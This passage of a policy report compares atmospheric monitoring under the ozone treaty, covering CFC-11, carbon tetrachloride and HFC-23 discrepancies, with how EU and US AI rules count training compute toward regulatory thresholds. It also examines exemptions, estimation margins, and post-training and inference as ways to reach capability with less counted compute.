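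Global CFC-11 emissions then fell to 52,000 ± 10,000 tonnes in 2019, 18,000 ± 6,000 less than in 2018 and about the same as in 2008–2012. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) used readings from Gosan and Hateruma to estimate eastern China's 2019 emissions at 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes, back to the level before 2013. The fall followed the first publication and coincided with tighter enforcement in China, which, according to UNEP, included new laboratory tests for CFC-11 in products. The timing suggests exposure helped, but it cannot show which measure mattered most.

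| Step | Date | Time since emissions began to rise |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions begin to rise | 2013 | – |
| Researchers publish the slowed decline | May 2018 | About 5 years |
| Researchers locate much of the source in eastern China | 2019 | About 6 years |
| Emissions return to their earlier level | 2019 | About 6 years |
| Researchers publish the fall | February 2021 | About 8 years |

Part of the five-year delay was unavoidable. Measurement error alone makes a single year's emissions uncertain by 1,500 to 3,000 tonnes, and the 2013 estimate was barely distinguishable from those for earlier years. The calculation also needs readings from after the year in question, so the 2017 estimate required data through mid-2018. But the 2014 estimate stood out clearly, and researchers spent the remaining years gathering more data and ruling out other explanations.

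By 2019, the extra emissions totalled between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that these would delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and the Antarctic ozone hole's by 0.5 to 3.1 years. The delay would have been much longer if emissions had stayed high. Total production was probably two to four times the extra emissions, because making and installing foam releases 25% to 45% of the gas. The rest is sealed in new insulation and will escape over the coming decades.

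### Carbon tetrachloride: when the assumption was wrong

The discrepancy for carbon tetrachloride was larger and lasted longer, but it led to a different conclusion. Emissions fell by about 1,600 tonnes a year between 2000 and 2009 but barely fell between 2010 and 2019, despite the ban on emissive uses.

According to Reimann and colleagues, known sources could not explain the measured total, so researchers raised the assumed feedstock loss from 0.5% to 4.3% of production.

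To take invented round numbers, suppose factories make 300,000 tonnes a year, air measurements imply emissions of 35,000 tonnes, and sources other than feedstock account for 22,000 tonnes. The remaining 13,000 tonnes are 4.3% of production. A loss rate of 0.5% would explain only 1,500 tonnes.

A loss rate found this way depends on every other figure in the calculation. If the other sources in the example emitted 27,000 tonnes instead of 22,000, the remainder would be 8,000 tonnes and the loss rate 2.7%. The revised rate also doesn't account for the 21,000 tonnes a year from old or unexplained sources. Some of the unexplained emissions could be factory loss, and other sources could be responsible for some of what now looks like factory loss.

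The search took so long partly because carbon tetrachloride emissions stayed too high without any sudden change, a pattern that leaking factories, forgotten waste sites and illegal sales could explain about equally well. CFC-11 emissions, by contrast, rose and then fell, so researchers could match the timing to a region and to a change in behaviour. Year-to-year changes in carbon tetrachloride emissions were little help because the two networks disagreed on them.

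### HFC-23: reported cuts that the air did not confirm

Factories make HCFC-22 by reacting chloroform with fluorine compounds, and some of the chloroform takes up too much fluorine and becomes HFC-23. There is little demand for the gas, so plants either destroy it or vent it. HFC-23 does almost no harm to ozone, but it stays in the air for about 228 years, and a tonne warms the climate as much as 12,690 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy it as far as practicable.

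China and India made about three-quarters of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, and both reported steep cuts in HFC-23 emissions. China reported eliminating 45% of its emissions in 2015, 93% in 2016 and 98% in 2017. India ordered all its producers to burn HFC-23 from October 2016.

*Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) compared those claims with measurements of the air. The bottom-up estimate multiplied reported HCFC-22 production by a typical by-product rate, subtracted the HFC-23 that countries said they had destroyed, and added the emissions that developed countries reported. For the top-down estimate, the researchers entered readings from five AGAGE stations into the twelve-box model.

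If the reports were right, global emissions should have fallen by 87% between 2014 and 2017, to 2,400 tonnes. Atmospheric measurements implied that emissions in 2017 were 12,500 ± 700 tonnes higher. Over 2015–2017, the gap totalled about 309 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, roughly what Spain emitted in 2017. In 2018 emissions reached 15,900 ± 900 tonnes, the highest on record at the time.

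The method probably doesn't explain the large gap, because the two estimates agreed well before 2006 and again between 2009 and 2012. The gap opened when countries began to report the new cuts. Stanley and colleagues offered two explanations, which could both be true. Plants may have destroyed less gas than governments reported, or factories may have made undeclared HCFC-22 and vented the by-product.

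Exposing the HFC-23 emissions did not bring the quick correction that followed the CFC-11 finding. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* extended the series and found that emissions peaked at 17,300 ± 800 tonnes in 2019 and fell to 14,100 ± 900 tonnes by 2023. The industry's summary of the *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025) put the unexplained gap in 2023 at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes, about the same as the year before. On these figures, reports account for at most about a fifth of actual emissions.

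### The carbon-credit years

Between 2006 and 2014, some plants had a financial reason to destroy HFC-23. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme, projects in developing countries earned credits for cutting greenhouse gases and sold them to developed countries, which counted them toward their own targets. Global HFC-23 emissions fell from 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009, then rose as the credits ended, reaching 14,500 in 2014. Reported destruction under the scheme peaked at 9,000 tonnes in 2011.

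The payments also gave plants a reason to make more of the by-product. China's figures for 2017 imply about 2.4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. At that rate, destroying the by-product from one tonne of HCFC-22 would avoid emissions equal to about 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The credits would be worth about $3,000 at an assumed price of $10 each, on top of whatever the HCFC-22 itself sold for. A plant could earn more credits by making more HCFC-22 than its customers wanted, or by running its reactors so that more HFC-23 formed.

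Air measurements cannot expose this kind of gaming. If a plant makes an extra tonne of HFC-23 for the credits and then burns it, nothing reaches the air, and the top-down and bottom-up estimates agree. The plant's false claim is that the tonne would have existed without the payment. So the agreement between 2009 and 2012 is good evidence that plants destroyed the gas they were paid to destroy, but it doesn't show how much of that gas they would have made anyway. To find that out, an investigator would need each plant's production records, to see whether output or the by-product rate rose when credits were available and fell when they ran out.

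### What the air cannot settle

CFC-113 from an illegal solvent plant is identical to CFC-113 that leaked from a legal feedstock plant, so air measurements alone cannot show whether anyone broke a rule. CFC-11 was an unusually clear case because it had few legal uses left. Emissions of other CFCs remain unexplained. Luke Western, an atmospheric scientist, told the trade magazine Chemical Processing that after excluding the possibilities they knew of, he and his colleagues still did not know the source of CFC-112a and could only speculate that somebody was using it as a solvent or a feedstock.

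Banks make new production harder to detect because researchers must first subtract the banks' emissions. Estimates of the CFC-11 still in banks in 2018 ranged from 900,000 to 2.3 million tonnes. If emissions from old products had kept declining at their 2002–2012 pace, only about 7,000 ± 6,000 tonnes of the 2019 emissions would be unexplained. According to an inventory by the treaty's technical advisers, banks were emptying faster, which would leave as much as 50,000 tonnes unexplained. The return of emissions to earlier levels in 2019 therefore does not prove that all illegal production had stopped.

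Stations can also track regional emissions only in parts of East Asia, Europe, North America and Australia, and in few other places. Even within China, local contamination left the Shangdianzi station near Beijing without a usable CFC-11 record after mid-2011. UNEP acknowledged that researchers could not locate the rest of the CFC-11 increase because there were too few stations. The Parties have since asked their scientific advisers for ways to fill the gaps in monitoring.

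## Which computation do AI rules count and leave out?

Air monitoring stations recorded CFC-11 whether or not any government had reported it, but a regulator usually starts from the developer's own figure for a model's training compute. That figure depends on which operations the developer has to count. The European Union has published the most detailed instructions on what to count, and they can leave out the largest single use of compute in a training effort.

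### Thresholds in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The law presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced ones, so it classes that model as a "systemic risk". The provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

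These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

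A provider above the threshold can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. The ozone treaty includes no equivalent power, so the Parties had to amend it to limit chemicals not on its original list.

The Act gives little detail on which operations count. Under its preamble, the count includes computation used for activities meant to make a model more capable before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The details are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

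The Commission reserved the right to revise the list as technology changes. Its guidelines are dated 18 July 2025; Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the year as 2026, probably by mistake. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act mostly postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and left the 10²⁵ threshold in place.

American thresholds are ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law doesn't mention synthetic data, reward models or distillation teachers. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

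New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, together with a compute cost above $100 million. It explicitly covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

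The 2023 US order, since rescinded, did not say which stages of training to add up. It also required companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, so the government would have known about some of the machines as well as the models.

### What the EU count includes

Under the European Commission's general rule, a provider adds up all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes every operation that directly helps change the model's parameters, so pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all count.

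Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the computation used to generate it, including the computation spent on samples the provider later discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. All 100 count, because the developer could not have picked the best ten without the other 90.

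Generating training data can take far more computation than learning from it, as it did for AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. Heim and co-authors Alexander Erben, Max Negele and Jaime Sevilla studied the program in a 2025 report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Choosing one move during self-play took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training on that move took about 10¹¹. A count limited to parameter updates would have included about 0.2% of the total.

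The EU count also includes the computation used to train any earlier model whose weights (the parameters set during training) a developer reuses. Suppose a developer trains two models with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and averages their weights into one model. Neither original model reaches the threshold, but the merged model does, with a count of 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same rule applies when a developer starts training from an existing model's weights.

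Heim and his co-authors would have counted some inherited computation less strictly. If a developer combined ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, they would have counted only the largest model's computation, here 10²⁵ FLOP, because combining models adds less capability than their total computation suggests. They acknowledged that a developer could hide computation by joining one large model to several slightly smaller ones. Adding up the computation of all the parts, as the Commission does, prevents this but may overstate what the combined model can do.

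### What the EU count leaves out

The European Commission listed six examples of computation that providers need not include, and gave reasons for three of them.

| Computation left out | Commission's reason |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | It does not make the model more capable |
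| Exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data | It improves the model only through what people learn from it |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | None given |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | None given |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | None given |

The last item arises when a chip that is short of memory discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. This adds operations without improving the model.

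A reward model scores another model's answers, and a developer uses the scores in reinforcement learning. The Commission uses "parent model" to mean the teacher model in distillation. Heim and his co-authors argued more fully for leaving out the computation used to train both. The Joint Research Centre published their study as outside advice, and the Commission has not adopted their reasons.

Under one proposal, an operation would count only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on that model's current state. Training a teacher model does neither, so it would not count, and its developer can use it to train many students. Running the teacher during distillation would still count.

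They also gave two practical reasons. Nobody can reliably work out how much of a teacher's computation ends up as capability in the student, and the teacher may belong to another company that does not publish its training compute. One public training set, UltraFeedback, used answers from 17 models, many from companies that had not disclosed that information.

The second reason is convincing when a developer uses someone else's model, but a developer that trained its own teacher knows how much computation that took. The attribution problem is also weaker than it looks, because the Commission faced it with merged weights and chose to count all of their computation. Under the current rules, past computation counts when capability is passed on through copied weights but not when it is passed on through outputs.

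The ozone treaty's closest counterpart to a teacher or reward model is the process agent. The Parties set a list of approved uses for process agents and limit each country's use and emissions. The EU exemptions for teachers and reward models have no such limits, so a student model's compute count is the same whether its teacher took 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP to train.

Whether work is exempt also depends on how the developer describes it. If a developer discards 90 of 100 samples, the compute for all 100 counts, but if the experiment fails and the developer discards everything, none of it counts. Red-teaming is exempt as a diagnostic exercise, but that reason no longer holds if the developer later trains on the transcripts.

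### Does the teacher count?

Some legal summaries, such as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), tell companies to include the FLOP used to create the original model when they distil or quantise it. This is right for quantisation, which stores the original model's parameters with fewer digits, so the quantised model still depends on the computation used to train them.

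For distillation, it contradicts the guidelines' annex, which says providers need not include computation used to train a parent model. The summary was about a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. That test uses a narrower count, limited to computation that directly contributes to the model's own parameter updates. Training a teacher updates the teacher's parameters, so it doesn't count toward the student's total under either test, unless the student starts from the teacher's weights.

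It is also unclear how the rules apply to a company that distils its own model. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary. It could therefore treat a distilled version of a systemic-risk model as that same model, with the same duties, without anyone adding up the smaller version's computation.

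The annex applies the teacher exemption "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", and the guidelines do not explain how the two passages fit together. The most natural reading is that a student with its own large pre-training run is a new model with its own count, while a student made by shrinking an existing model is more likely to be a version of that model. The Court of Justice could decide otherwise.

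If the teacher itself exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP and its developer sells it in the EU, the developer must notify the European Commission. A teacher kept for internal use is harder to classify, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. But on its question-and-answer page, the Commission treats internal use as putting a model on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others. The Commission does not say there whether training a student qualifies.

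### One model, four totals

The ledger below uses invented figures for one student model with its own pre-training run. Amounts are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the European threshold is 10.

| Computation | Amount used | Pre-training only | EU count | EU count, synthetic data published | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | – | 3 | 3 | 3 |
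| Private synthetic data | 2 | – | 2 | – | 2 |
| Training the reward model | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| Training the teacher | 50 | – | – | – | 50 |
| **Total** | **62** | **6** | **11** | **9** | **62** |

The total varies about tenfold across the columns, although the developer trains the same model in the same way in each. Counting only pre-training would put the model well below the threshold, while the EU count puts it just above. Most of the computation behind the model went into the teacher, which appears only in the last column.

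The rule on discarded samples determines whether the presumption applies here. If the developer trained on one sample in ten, as in the Commission's example, counting only the chosen samples would reduce the compute counted for synthetic data from 2 to 0.2. The total would then be 9.2, and the presumption would not apply.

Publishing the synthetic data lowers the EU count from 11 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the developer no longer has to count the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP it used to generate the data. Neither the computation nor the model changes. Other developers could then train on the data without counting that computation either, so it would not appear in anyone's total. The annex does not specify when the data must become public or how long it must stay available.

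Public data is exempt because a developer that downloads text from the web often can't tell which parts a model wrote, let alone how much computation each part took. A developer that generated the data itself and has records of the computation doesn't have this problem. The Commission could remove the incentive by exempting public synthetic data only for developers that had no part in making it.

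Publishing would let competitors use data that took a lot of computation to make, so many developers would probably rather accept the extra duties. The option is most attractive to a company that already publishes its data or whose total is only slightly above the threshold.

The test that Heim and his co-authors proposed would have given 9 with or without publication. They preferred to leave out reusable synthetic data altogether, because its value does not depend on the model that trains on it. They also wanted the count to be the same whether a company generates data or buys it. But they acknowledged that the Act's preamble names synthetic data generation as an activity that counts, which limited how far the Commission could follow them.

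The same model would total at least 9 under California's definition, from pre-training plus reinforcement learning. The law's threshold is 100 in these units, so the model would fall outside it under any of the four totals.

### What a 30% margin allows

The European Commission lets providers estimate training compute by any method, as long as they believe the true total is within 30% of the estimate they report. It allowed this margin because providers often have to estimate the total before training ends.

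If a provider reports 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure can therefore be anywhere between 5.95 × 10²⁴ and 11.05 × 10²⁴ (8.5 × 0.7 and 8.5 × 1.3). The model in the ledger, at 11 × 10²⁴, is within that range. If its provider honestly estimated 8.5 × 10²⁴, the provider would not notify the Commission, even though the model had crossed the threshold.

If a provider reports between about 7.7 and 10, the true total could be above the threshold of 10, since 7.7 × 1.3 is about 10. A report just under the threshold could mean a true total of nearly 13. Because the 30% margin is a share of the reported figure, a provider can understate the true total by at most 23%. If the margin were a share of the true total, the provider could report the ledger's 11 as 7.7.

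A provider whose best estimate is 11 cannot report 8.5 and rely on the margin. It must also document its assumptions and uncertainties. But a best estimate depends on several assumptions, and a provider can choose a reasonable value for each that lowers the total.

The hardware method shows how much depends on one of them. It multiplies four numbers:

- training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × average utilisation

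Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s run for 30 days. At full speed they would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40% utilisation the total is 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the 10²⁵ threshold, and at 33% it is 8.6 × 10²⁴, which is below it. Heim and his co-authors put typical utilisation for language models at between 20% and 60%. A developer can measure the real value once training starts, so this uncertainty matters most for estimates made before then.

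The other method is a shortcut that multiplies six by the number of parameters and the amount of training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7% more. The shortcut's estimates differed more from the first method's, by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models whose developers had published enough information.

Heim and his co-authors wanted providers to report both estimates and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If one method gives 8.5 and the other gives 11.9, or 1.4 times as much, the mean is 10.06 and the model crosses the threshold. Under the Commission's rule, the provider can choose one method and report 8.5 if it believes that figure is accurate.

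The Commission also counts every floating-point operation equally, however many digits the chip uses. Using fewer digits lets a chip perform more operations in the same time, and a model trained that way is almost as capable for the same number of operations. Training that replaces most multiplications with very simple operations is a harder case. Heim and his co-authors suggested, based on energy figures, that the usual multiplier of six might fall as low as 0.16 for one such design, BitNet. Developers have not shown that they can train a frontier model this way. If they did, a count in FLOP would include only a small part of the work. California's wording also covers integer operations, so it would probably include more.

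### Does less computation mean a weaker model?

In 2024, Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that a compute threshold is hard to circumvent. Their argument assumes that training with less computation produces a weaker model. The evidence for this is strongest for pre-training. A comparison of 231 language models found that models trained with more computation predicted text better, and that newer models did better than older ones trained with the same amount.

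In a paper published the same year, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker criticised compute thresholds, arguing that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that no clear scientific reasoning supports either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. She also objected that training compute does not capture data quality or better techniques, which can matter as much as scale. Fixed numbers go out of date quickly, she argued, and the rules she examined did not specify how to count compute for newer designs. Heim and his co-authors summarised her objections in 2025 and replied to each.

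In reply, Heim and his co-authors agreed that better algorithms would let smaller models do what once took more computation. They relied on the Commission's power to classify such models by their capabilities, and recommended using the threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also agreed that regulators should explain more clearly why they chose the threshold they did.

Heim and Koessler were partly making a different comparison from Hooker. At a given time and with the same techniques, a developer that cuts computation loses capability. Over several years, or between developers with different data and methods, a model trained with less computation can easily be more capable. A company deciding whether to stay under 10²⁵ this year faces the loss in capability, but a regulator setting a number for the next five years has to account for changes over time and differences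 between developers.

Newer evidence has weakened the link further, mainly for post-training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute budget for its R1 model on post-training that improved the model's reasoning, and Heim and his co-authors wrote that they would not have expected such a large share a year earlier. They also cited an experiment in which specialised training, using about 2% of a small model's original training compute, raised its score on a set of school maths problems from 45% to 68%. Small models still reason less flexibly across subjects, so a gain on one test overstates how much they have caught up with larger ones.

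One post-training step for Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's training total. The model's average score across several tests rose from 58.2 to 61.2. This gain was small, but Heim and his co-authors noted that such techniques can greatly improve particular skills, including ones that matter for safety. These techniques would barely change a model's FLOP count.

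This evidence shows that the number of operations is a less reliable guide to what a model can do than it used to be, especially near the threshold. With good post-training, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations may be more capable than one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations that lacks it. The evidence doesn't overturn the claim that the most capable models need large amounts of pre-training.

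Heim and Koessler's argument doesn't cover the developer in the ledger, which lowers its EU count from 11 to 9 by publishing data, without changing its model. It also doesn't cover a developer that replaces counted pre-training with help from a teacher model whose training is exempt. Heim and his co-authors did warn that any definition gives developers a reason to adopt designs that "comply technically while circumventing the spirit of compute accounting".

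They also recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶, because 10²⁵ would soon cover too many models for the Commission to examine properly. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10²⁵ by dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since each operation now yields more capability, but the Commission's limited staff is a reason to raise it. At 10²⁶, both the model in the ledger and its teacher would be exempt under every count.

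## Can post-training or inference replace counted pre-training?

The European and Californian counts include reinforcement learning but leave out the computation a finished model uses to answer users. A developer therefore has two ways to lower its total while keeping most of the capability. It can replace pre-training with a smaller amount of post-training, if each operation of post-training adds more capability. Or it can train a weaker model and run it for longer on each question.

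### Learning from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks needs problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. For each problem, the developer uses compute to generate several attempts, score them, and adjust the parameters to favour the better ones.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four succeed, for an average score of 0.25. In a simple version of the method, each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, although the developer has already used compute on the attempts.

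Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, published the costs of one such run in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Each update of its larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, used 16 attempts at each of 1,568 problems, or about 25,000 attempts of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens (text fragments) each. Generating the attempts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, updating the parameters for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%.

Other developers report a different split. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found that generating attempts used 87% of the energy in the final post-training of Olmo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI. The chips that updated the parameters were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for attempts to finish.

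Generation looks much smaller when measured in FLOP than in chip time. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses a common rule of thumb that generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, which makes generation a quarter of the total. Generation takes far more than a quarter of the chip time because a model produces tokens one after another, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% in pre-training.

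A developer that moves a fixed budget from pre-training to reinforcement learning will therefore usually report fewer operations. *Thomson* (2026), which uses the EU's hardware method, applies 85% utilisation to continued pre-training and 35% and 56% to two stages of reinforcement learning. These figures are much higher than Epoch's, perhaps because the two sources define utilisation differently, but in both sources utilisation is lower for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

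A single compute total also doesn't show how the developer used that compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that the same amount can go to a larger model, more attempts, more updates or better grading.

### What a little post-training bought

In 2025, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that they believed OpenAI had built from it. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics test called MATH. They estimated that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, so the 10% is an informed guess.

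DeepSeek disclosed more about R1-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 updates. The Epoch and DeepMind writers put the compute for this reinforcement learning at one-fifth of pre-training, the same share that Heim and his co-authors cited. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives a much lower figure of 100,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or 3.75% of pre-training.

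The lower figure is easier to believe. Epoch estimated 6 × 10²³ operations, but an H800 running at its full 16-bit speed for 100,000 hours would perform only about 3.6 × 10²³. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double the chip's speed, but chips run well below their peak. If 3.75% is right, the gain per operation was even larger than the 2025 analysis suggested.

GPT-5 may be the clearest case of post-training substituting for pre-training. OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch estimated that new reasoning methods let them cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training with $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million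 of pre-training with the older kind.

A tenfold cut in pre-training is as large as the gap between the European and Californian thresholds. A developer that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training could reach a similar level of capability with 10²⁵ plus about 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning. Its total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ would be just above the European threshold and far below the Californian one, even though both rules count all of those operations.

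These comparisons share a weakness, because the reasoning models also spend more computation on each answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford tried to separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably derived from it. When he held the length of reasoning fixed, reinforcement learning accounted for a small part of the improvement. Most of it came from using about 30 times as much reasoning, which the training had made useful. On his reading, a complete count of training operations would still leave out most of the computation behind the gain.

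### How large post-training has become

In 2025 the Epoch and DeepMind writers estimated that developers were increasing the compute used for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months. Pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training had started from a very small base. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* put it at under 0.01% of pre-training compute for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and under 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, though both developers also trained on reasoning examples from other companies' models.

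The largest share comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor used 85% of the model's total compute for additional training and reinforcement learning.

| Model | Post-training relative to pre-training | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% | Estimated FLOP |
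| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% | Estimated FLOP |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | Chip-hours |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | About 9% | Chip-hours |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Roughly 17% | Estimated dollars |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | A chart that its developer, xAI, showed at launch |
| Composer 2.5 | Nearly 600%, including some further pre-training | Cursor's own figure |

The MiMo figure is a calculation from Xiaomi's data. Xiaomi pre-trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, with 42 billion parameters active per token, which comes to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual approximation. Epoch estimated that DeepSeek's base model cost about $6 million for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At that price per FLOP, MiMo's pre-training would have cost about $15 million, compared with the $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning.

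Post-training's share looks much smaller in FLOP than in spending. Xiaomi's published timeline covers 30 updates of 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. If that was the whole run, it took about 3 × 10²² to 4 × 10²² FLOP at eight operations per parameter per token, or half a percent of the pre-training FLOP. The true share is higher because this estimate omits grading and discarded attempts, but it is probably still far below the share of spending. A regulator that looks only at the FLOP total could easily conclude that post-training hardly mattered to this model.

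Most of the chip time spent on reinforcement learning may never be counted. Morrison and colleagues found that 91% to 93% of this time for Olmo 3 went to development, such as testing reward designs and settings, and the rest went to the final runs. The European count excludes exploratory research.

### Have the returns lasted?

Ord argued that the early gains took little compute only because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. He used charts that OpenAI published with o1, in which a hundredfold increase in inference raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference. Later comparisons roughly fit this. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for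 o3 as for o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score.

When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises total compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training amount, which makes little difference to a developer trying to stay under a threshold. Once the two use equal compute, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pre-training amount, which could put the developer far over the threshold.

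Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how steeply the returns fall, noting that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes and that Ord's slopes rest on few data points. Better algorithms also change the slope. One experiment found a method that improved more than twice as fast as a standard one, although at a much smaller scale than o1. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure of 10,000, but they do not affect Ord's point about cost, which follows from arithmetic once reinforcement learning rivals pre-training.

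Controlled experiments suggest that reinforcement learning works better on top of more pre-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on records of human chess games, then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score by about the same amount, and this gain was larger for models with more pre-training. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a related result, that larger language models generally learn more from the same compute.

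Shen and colleagues also tested whether a model could solve a puzzle at least once in 16 tries. Reinforcement learning barely improved that measure for the larger models, and more pre-training often helped more. Reinforcement learning mostly made the models more reliable at puzzles they could already solve occasionally, although on some hard puzzles it led them to find correct moves they had almost never played before. When the researchers trained a language model on mathematical text, more pre-training again led to larger gains from reinforcement learning, as it had for the chess models.

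Returns to reinforcement learning had not run out by October 2026. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 over its reinforcement learning run. But the model generally used more tokens as its scores improved, which Ord's account predicts. The evidence fits the view that a developer can cut counted pre-training compute roughly tenfold once, at low cost, by using more post-training or inference. A second tenfold cut would leave a weaker base model that needed much more reinforcement learning.

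### Spending more on each answer

Inference can add capability in three main ways, one of which is to let the model reason for longer, writing out intermediate steps and checking them before it answers. Each token requires another pass through the model, so ten times as much reasoning takes at least ten times as much compute.

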